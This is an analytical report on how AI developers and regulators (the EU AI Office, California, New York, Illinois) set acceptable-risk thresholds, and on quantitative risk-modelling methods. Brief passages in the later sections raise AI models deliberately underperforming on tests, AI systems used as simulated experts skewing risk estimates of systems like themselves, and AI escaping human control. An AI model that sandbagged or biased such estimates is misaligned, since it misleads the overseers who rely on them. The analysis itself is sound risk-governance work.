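Commitment 4 of the safety chapter covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company first defines tiers for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company may use different criteria for a risk if tiers don't suit it, but not for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or harmful manipulation.

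The company then describes how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also explain how this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. Its framework must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will pass the next tier.

The Code requires the company to leave an "appropriate" safety margin when it applies its criteria to a model, but doesn't specify the margin's size. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that don't reveal everything the model can do, and for safeguards that users get around.

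Finally, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. This duty to stop is firmer than what most developers have written for themselves, and it covers development as well as release.

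The company also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework closely follows this requirement.

### What "measurable" applies to

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises this part of the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The final text is looser, because the tiers that must be measurable are tiers of capability. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the Code lets them do so in words, and gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples.

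In a hypothetical case, two developers each set a tier at a 60 per cent success rate on a series of hacking tasks. Both allow 10 percentage points for weak testing and 5 for later improvements, so they treat a model as having reached the tier once it scores 45 per cent. From that point, the first developer requires filters that stop 90 per cent of malicious requests and the second requires 99.9 per cent, so the first lets through a hundred times as many. Both have a measurable tier, a safety margin and a rule for stopping, so the first has broken the Code only if its justification isn't good enough.

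AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. Tiers do set capability levels in advance, but the article overstates how much they limit discretion, because a tier, like any capability threshold, can trigger more safeguards without settling whether they are enough.

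A company may also have some test results before it has to confirm its framework. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It can change the framework later if it records how and why in a changelog.

### What the AI Office can do about a lax level

The developer initially sets the acceptable level of risk, but the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The office can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict access to a model, and that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

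The AI Office has not published a figure to compare with a developer's criteria, but the Code gives it several grounds for objecting to them. The developer's tiers and safety margin must be appropriate, and it must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable. Signatories also accept that they will often need to match at least the state of the art, and that they should be cautious where data are poor. Officials could tell the first developer in the example that filters stopping 90 per cent of malicious requests are inadequate when a competitor's stop 99.9 per cent.

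Officials can raise that objection only while another company does better. If every company's filters stopped 90 per cent, officials would have to argue that the remaining risk was too high in itself, and they would need their own standard for how much risk is acceptable. Still, an undefined word in a law differs from the same word in a company's policy, because a regulator can dispute the developer's interpretation.

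The European Commission has said it will focus enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, so a challenge to a lax limit is most likely to begin with the company's justification. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions partly set by the developers, who don't have to identify decisions such as when to stop testing as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It might expose the gap between the two filters in the example, but it wouldn't settle whether 90 per cent was enough.

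Assessing such justifications also takes expertise. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting issued a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calling for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computing threshold, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If the AI Office had to read hundreds of reports, it would have little time to question the reasoning in any of them.

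### Enforcement since August 2026

The clearest guidance so far concerns marginal risk. On 3 August, the AI Office published a report on a July meeting of a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office says that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. OpenAI's clause about competitors already has such conditions, but the guidance means that OpenAI may not be the only judge of whether it has met them. The guidance limits how far companies can excuse a risk by pointing to their rivals, but doesn't specify how large the risk may be.

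The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The reported topics don't specifically include how developers decide what risk is acceptable, though questions about safety could cover it.

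By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or rejected any developer's acceptance criteria by the beginning of December. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

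xAI's June framework would make a good test. As a signatory of the safety chapter, the company needs measurable tiers, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. The public version states no thresholds. If the unredacted version doesn't either, it is hard to see how xAI complies.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework describing their approach to several subjects, including the use of national standards. They must also assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

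According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, or failing to comply with its own framework. The last of these makes a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer promises not to release a model that fails a certain test and then releases it, the state can seek a penalty.

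But SB 53 sets no standard for what a developer promises. It defines a catastrophic risk by its severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it doesn't set a probability above which a developer must stop. A company whose framework permits a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an incident could comply with SB 53, while a company that promises to stay below 1 in 100,000 and reaches 1 in 50,000 could be in breach, even though its risk would be 500 times lower than the first company's framework permits.

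Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The public disclosures also no longer include risk assessments of models used inside a company. Companies instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office.

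### New York's test of unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The version she signed contained a risk test that barred deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act defined critical harm but left regulators and courts to interpret "unreasonable".

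This was a duty to meet a standard, whatever the developer's own framework permitted. A developer could not deploy an unreasonably dangerous model, and would not have made the final decision on whether its model passed. The duty set no numerical limit, but British safety law shows that courts can work with an undefined test of reasonableness. However, a developer might not learn where the limit was until a dispute over a model reached court.

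Hochul had signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the amendment replaced much of the text with that of California's law but kept several important provisions of the original. The amendment appears to have removed the bar on deployment, since California's law has no equivalent.

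The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, both states require developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a developer must explain its method but can choose the threshold. New York also requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and to send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

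### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first American law to require large developers to have annual independent audits of their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

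*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. This is an improvement, because a company can no longer be the only one to check whether it kept its promises. The act also sets publication requirements for the audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). But the audit is of the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the audit's value depends on how the framework is worded. If a framework caps a filter's failure rate at 1 per cent, an auditor can examine the test data and report a breach. But if it promises to "sufficiently minimise" risk, the auditor can check little more than whether the right people met and signed the decision.

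The state laws look similar on acceptable risk, but lawyers disagree about how well they fit together overall. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and effectively a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork.

| Law | Status | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | AI Office, with fines and powers over market access |
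| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | State penalties for not following the framework |
| New York, RAISE as first signed | Amended in March 2026 | The act, through the word "unreasonable" | Regulators and courts |
| New York, RAISE as amended | In force from January 2027 | The developer | A state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | The developer | Annual independent audit |

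At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes, although Trump called it "morally binding". All three promises concern process, so a company could keep them while accepting any level of risk.

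### Why liability can reward vague wording

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises, without specifying what they must promise, makes precise promises riskier to write. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and has promised that its filters will stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. Each release has a 10 per cent chance of falling short, and the state has a 50 per cent chance of proving it. At $1 million per violation, the expected penalty is

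6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $300,000 a year.

If the developer instead promises "robust" filters, the chance of proving a violation might fall to 1 per cent, which would cut the expected penalty to $6,000 even though the filters are the same. A lawyer would therefore advise the company to make the vaguer promise.

The fines are small for a company that spends billions on its models, so they alone are unlikely to determine how it words its framework. A proven violation could do more harm through lost customers, lawsuits and political attention. When California's legislators cut the maximum penalty by 90%, they weakened both the pressure to keep promises and the incentive to word them vaguely.

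The European rules partly correct the incentive to be vague, even though their fines are much larger. Signatories must make their tiers measurable and justify them, so vague tiers alone can put a company in breach. Vagueness is still safer where the Code allows it, such as in the description of how much risk remains after safeguards.

### What developers published after SB 53 took effect

Some frameworks published in 2026 seem to support this argument. xAI removed both its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect, so it could no longer be penalized for releasing another model that failed one. OpenAI's compliance document repeats California's severity figures but omits the voluntary framework's halt to development for Critical models. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

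The dates only partly support the idea that legal liability led companies to use vague wording. Anthropic removed most of its numbers in October 2024 and OpenAI adopted "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, both before SB 53 became law. xAI renewed its limits in December 2025, three months after the governor signed the act. The companies have also given other reasons for their changes, such as competition and unreliable tests. Liability may have reinforced an existing habit of vague wording.

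Developers have also kept making some precise promises. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic committed to a Risk Report every three to six months, and it twice clarified its threshold for automated research. A company can be fairly sure of keeping these promises because it controls when it publishes a report, and crossing the research threshold leads to more work but not to a forced halt. A limit on remaining risk is much harder to guarantee, because attackers adapt and tests can be wrong. If liability is affecting the frameworks, it probably does so by encouraging developers to make their precise promises about process.

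The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that definite wording can be risky for a developer. It arose in February 2026, when California could already penalise a company for breaking its own framework. If OpenAI's table had called only for "appropriate" safeguards, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for alleging a breach.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that even vague frameworks are informative. Once every large developer has to publish one, customers, journalists and legislators can see which companies avoid committing themselves. SaferAI's scores depended on published texts, as did the discovery that xAI had released models that failed the company's own limit. Disclosure laws also let legislators avoid setting a numerical risk limit before anyone knows how to estimate the risk well. If they set it too high, developers might treat it as permission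 to take that much risk.

This reply is strongest where readers can compare specific claims, such as when one framework requires protection against state-backed thieves and another doesn't. Readers can't compare two undefined uses of "acceptable", however many documents the companies publish. The laws also do little to improve the quality of these documents. Illinois encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

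A legislature could reduce developers' incentive to be vague without setting a risk limit itself. It could require every framework to state the highest estimated risk at which the developer would still release a model, and penalise developers more heavily for omitting this figure than for exceeding it and promptly reporting that they had. California already exempts false statements made in good faith, but the exemption does not appear to cover a developer that exceeds its own limit in good faith.

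## Attempts to calculate the risk and set a number

Even if a law required every developer to state the most risk it would accept, someone would still have to estimate each model's risk and compare it with that limit. A government could choose the limit without learning anything new about AI, because the choice is a judgement about values. The risk estimate is a forecast based on very little data. Researchers have developed several forecasting methods since 2024, but they have few ways to check the results.

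### The case for a risk threshold

A company that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, it might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. They want companies to state such limits in advance, partly because risk limits express different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company could unknowingly set a capability threshold for cyberattacks that allows far more expected harm than its threshold for biology.

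The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on how many attackers there are and what they want.

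Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose a limit on risk, map the ways a model could cause harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the same analysis shows which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The company would then base decisions about particular models mostly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. It could also compare a risk estimate with the limit directly, but only as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

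This was reasonable advice in June 2024, when capability tests could still show that most models were below the thresholds. Once a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI's Astra has in cybersecurity, the developer also needs to work out how strong its safeguards must be to keep risk below a set limit.

Capability thresholds also tend to capture only the possibility of harm and neglect outside conditions, such as how many people are trying to cause it. Ziosi and colleagues cite Caputo and colleagues (2025) for this criticism and list them among the researchers who would make the thresholds more robust with quantitative risk tiers and models of how harm occurs. A risk tier is a band of estimated risk with its own rule. With two limits, for example, a company would never go ahead if the risk were above the upper limit, would need specified safeguards to go ahead if it were between the two,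 and would need nothing extra if it were below the lower one. Britain's rules for workplace risks have much the same structure.

### Estimating in bands

Risk assessments for reactors assume that engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI system, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic search instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they ask how it could lead to harm, whether because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They trace the possible routes both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

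To estimate how likely a route is, the assessors multiply three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 50, 10 and 1 per cent, the result is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Assessors place each route in a band of likelihood and a band of severity rather than reporting an exact figure, and these bands can span orders of magnitude. This is an honest way to present a rough estimate, and it works better for ranking dangers than for checking them against a fixed limit. If a route falls in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 3,000, assessors can't tell from the band whether the system passes.

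### What SaferAI's models calculate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for actual figures. They developed their method at SaferAI, mostly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario it calculates the yearly harm as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) against small businesses. The team's initial lists allow 560 combinations. The team cut these to a small set by dropping implausible ones and favouring attacks that criminals have used before.

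The analysts split each attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection, and multiply the steps' probabilities of success. If each of five steps works half the time, the whole attack works about 3 per cent of the time. If AI help raises each step's success rate to 60 per cent, the attack works almost 8 per cent of the time, so modest help at each step more than doubles the attacker's success rate.

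They first fill in these values for a world without AI help, using crime statistics, incident reports and expert advice. To test whether reviewers checked the values, they sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but he was only one reviewer, working in the field he knew best.

The next stage uses benchmark scores. Cybench is a public set of hacking exercises that the analysts can rank by difficulty. They pick about five and, for each, ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step using a model that could reliably solve that exercise but nothing harder. The answers form a curve that maps benchmark performance to probability. Suppose experts say 30 per cent for a model that can solve a medium exercise and 50 per cent for one that can solve a hard exercise. The analysts can then assign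 40 per cent to a new model that scores halfway between the two, without consulting the experts again.

Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the answers, and everyone may then revise. For every value, they give a lowest and highest plausible figure, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is within the range. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, and few people have the knowledge of both AI and cybercrime needed to do it.

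SaferAI therefore also tried language models as substitutes for human experts. It instructed a model to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity experts, one of them a professional who simulates attacks on large companies, and averaged the answers. The estimated effect of AI help was consistent, differing by at most 3.6 percentage points when the team based the estimates on two different hacking benchmarks. It is less clear whether the estimates were accurate, because the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. They also rated a model with top marks on Cybench as much less useful to real attackers than the human experts did, on the grounds that the benchmark's exercises are artificial puzzles. If that rating is too low, the cheaper method will underestimate the risk.

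### From opinions to a range of damage

To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a probability curve. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average of the curve is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6,

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve. If an expert thinks 20 attacks a year most likely, and the fitted curve runs from 5 to 95, the average is (5 + 80 + 95) ÷ 6, or 30. It is higher than the best guess because the expert considers very large numbers more plausible than very small ones are far below it.

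A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which damage exceeds a given amount, such as $1 billion, is the estimated probability of exceeding it. Each run uses a single expert's curves, to avoid mixing one person's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers.

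SaferAI applied the method in nine cyber risk models, published in a companion paper by Barrett and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues report that in these models AI increases the danger across types of attack. In some scenarios attackers gain new abilities, in others they can attack more often, and in others less skilled people can take part.

Each model covers one scenario. Murray and colleagues would like a total that a developer could compare with its risk tolerance, but they found that credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to give up breadth.

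### An invented calculation

A simplified case with invented figures shows how much a risk estimate can depend on one input. Suppose 2,000 criminal groups each try one ransomware attack a year. Without a certain AI model, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. That makes 40 successful attacks and $200 million in damage a year.

The developer now considers releasing the model. Its analysts expect 5 per cent of the groups to use it, and expect the success rate of those groups to rise to 5 per cent. The added harm is

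2,000 × 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.02) × $5 million = $15 million a year.

The developer's framework allows a model to add at most $50 million in harm a year, so this model passes by a wide margin. But the calculation assumes that 5 per cent of criminals will use the model, which is a guess because it hasn't been released yet. If the share is 50 per cent, the added harm is ten times larger.

| | No model | 5% of groups use it | 50% of groups use it |
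|---|---|---|---|
| Groups using the model | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 43 | 70 |
| Total damage | $200 million | $215 million | $350 million |
| Added by the model | – | $15 million | $150 million |
| Against the limit of $50 million | – | Passes | Fails |

The calculation also assumes that the model attracts no new criminals. If it attracted 500 more groups with the same 5 per cent success rate, they would add 25 successes and $125 million, which alone would exceed the limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own risk models, which don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably tempt more people.

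The developer can get either verdict by choosing the share, which a critic could say makes the limit useless. The developer's rule could prevent this by requiring it to use the pessimistic end of the range. If the analysts can't rule out a share of 50 per cent, the model fails until safeguards remove at least two-thirds of the harm it would add. The calculation also shows that the share is the input most worth investigating. The developer could study how criminals took up its earlier models, which would narrow the range more than another round of benchmark tests.

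### What the estimates leave out

A scenario model covers only the attacks that someone thought of. SaferAI's selection favours familiar attacks, and Murray and colleagues accept that it could miss a new kind of attacker using a new method on a new target. They defend the selection for forecasts of about a year because they expect novel attacks to be a small part of the total in that time. Their method also tends to underestimate rare, extreme losses, so they recommend modelling those separately.

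For such reasons, experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. Under a pass-fail criterion, an AI model fails if the risk from the scenarios modelled already exceeds the developer's limit, since adding more scenarios can only increase it. If the risk comes in under the limit, the developer has learned much less, because the scenarios it left out might take the risk over. This suggests that risk models give better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one, provided the estimates for the modelled scenarios aren't themselves too high.

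Attackers and defenders also react to each other. A criminal whose method stops working tries another, whereas a reactor part doesn't adapt to the safety system. Most risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence. Modellers can include reactions, but each one adds values that somebody has to guess.

Links between values cause a similar problem. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If each task succeeds 10 per cent of the time, both succeed 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts to judge each step assuming the earlier ones worked. But the number of possible links grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five values have 10 pairs and ten values have 45.

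Krystal Jackson and other researchers have proposed a different design for cyber risk, a Bayesian network, which represents such links explicitly. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on its direct causes, and it can include the defences as well as the attack. This design also requires many guesses. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

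The estimates for every scenario start from test scores, so they will all be too low if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability or the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues did not include the chance of this, but they expect it would outweigh any other input.

### Checking an estimate against events

Insurers can compare their flood models with actual floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model for AI catastrophes without the outcomes the model is supposed to help prevent. Waiting wouldn't help much either, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

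Predictions about common crimes are easier to check. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems approach the maximum score on BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, attackers at one level of skill will each carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, which both steal and lock a victim's data. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security firms to see. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals don't change, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase attacks could fit almost any result.

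This comparison is hard to make in practice because AI systems improve at the same time as attacks change, so a rise in crime is hard to attribute to one level of AI ability. Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, add that incident records rarely show what part AI played and that sources disagree widely about damage. The comparison group is also disappearing, since there may soon be few attackers who don't use AI. Even so, Jackson and colleagues regard checks against real outcomes as missing from AI risk modelling.

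As a partial substitute, they suggest testing one piece of a risk model at a time. Researchers could give a hacking task to two groups of novices, only one of which has an AI system, and compare the difference in their success with what the risk model assumed for that step. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such trials so that it can't adjust them afterwards. A result that matched the prediction would support the model's assumption about that step, but it wouldn't show how many criminals there are or what they will do.

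Jackson and several of her co-authors have proposed such models themselves, and four of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so they have reason to want the field to succeed. That makes their account of its weaknesses more convincing.

### Estimates bent to pass

A numerical limit gives a developer an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 without anyone having to falsify data. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one would judge how much a model helps with the idea, another with obtaining the material, and others with producing, preparing and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily manipulate the overall estimate.

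Using a different assessor for each stage protects against one person's bias but not against a shared one. If all five assessors' estimates are 30 per cent too low, the product is 0.7⁵, or about a sixth, of the correct value. An error of 30 per cent would be very hard to detect at any single stage. Outside assessors would help, as would a regulator that makes its own estimate, but neither has a better accident record to work from.

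A developer that uses language models as experts might be asking an AI system to estimate the danger of systems very much like it. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems could recognise what the estimate is for and give answers that don't serve its purpose. They still leave the method open, because human experts are so scarce, but want people to oversee it.

Ziosi and colleagues warn of false precision, where a figure looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Giving a range reduces this danger, though in these models the range is also an expert's opinion. Adding detail can increase the danger, because a risk model with forty inputs looks more rigorous than one with four but may give a less stable result if most of the forty are guesses.

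A committee that finds a risk "acceptable" without calculating it faces the same lack of data, the same adaptable attackers and the same pressure to approve the release, and it has not written down the assumptions that a critic would need to find a mistake. In the ransomware example, anyone who thinks the 5 per cent share is too low can propose another value and show how the result changes. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both, and a developer can act on that without trusting either estimate.

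That is a good reason to publish estimates, but not to let them automatically determine whether a model is released. When the plausible range runs from far below the limit to far above it, the result depends mainly on the rule for handling uncertainty.

### Added risk or total risk

The limit in the ransomware example applies to marginal risk, the $15 million of damage that the model adds. A $50 million limit on total damage would make little sense for one developer, since criminals already do $200 million of damage without its model. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the increase where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. They would express it as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. A danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, has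 no earlier level to subtract.

The dispute is mostly about what to measure the increase from. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. This choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a developer compares each model with the one before it, and five models in a row each add $40 million a year in damage. Each stays under the $50 million limit, but together they add $200 million, doubling the original damage. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing with competitors has the same effect across the industry. If companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too.

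Comparing a new system's risk with that of existing systems can be a legitimate test. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. This works because existing railways are already acceptably safe and don't become more dangerous every few months. Frontier AI has no such stable baseline. Anthropic reasonably argues that holding back one model may prevent little harm if similar ones are available, but this concerns a single decision and doesn't show that the overall level of danger is acceptable.

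Developers could solve part of the problem by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, the world before any AI system gave attackers serious help. The five increases of $40 million would then count as $200 million. Someone would need to estimate that baseline soon, while there are still records of attacks without AI. A regulator could also consider both the added risk and the total, as the NRC does when an operator wants to change a reactor.

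### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI disaster have no say in a company's decisions, and the company benefits from a looser limit. Developers' technical knowledge is a reason to involve them in estimating the risk, but it doesn't qualify them to decide how much danger other people should accept.

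Regulators have no ready-made figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the authority. Some regulators have looked at the risks people take in ordinary life, such as driving, and many have borrowed limits from other industries. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The shipping industry did so by calculating the economic benefit society receives from aviation per death and applying the same ratio to ships. It measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of AI in fields such as basic science.

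The public could take part through consultations or panels of people with different interests, as some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues propose. Participants don't need to understand AI to discuss whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths is too high for a given benefit. They may well disagree, but company executives currently decide this without asking the public.

For estimating the risk, some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. The paper also says an organisation must not both advise a developer and audit it, a rule that would constrain SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. Another idea was an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models. Participants noted that governments had pressed that panel to be cautious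 in its findings, and AI companies and their governments would have similar motives. Because a detailed model of how to carry out an attack would help attackers, participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted bodies.

A limit for society has to cover all developers together. If five companies each allow themselves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same kind of disaster, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. A similar problem arose in American rocket-launch rules, which once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the sum. For AI, somebody would have to divide the total among competing companies and decide what to do when a sixth enters the market, which no company can do in its own framework.
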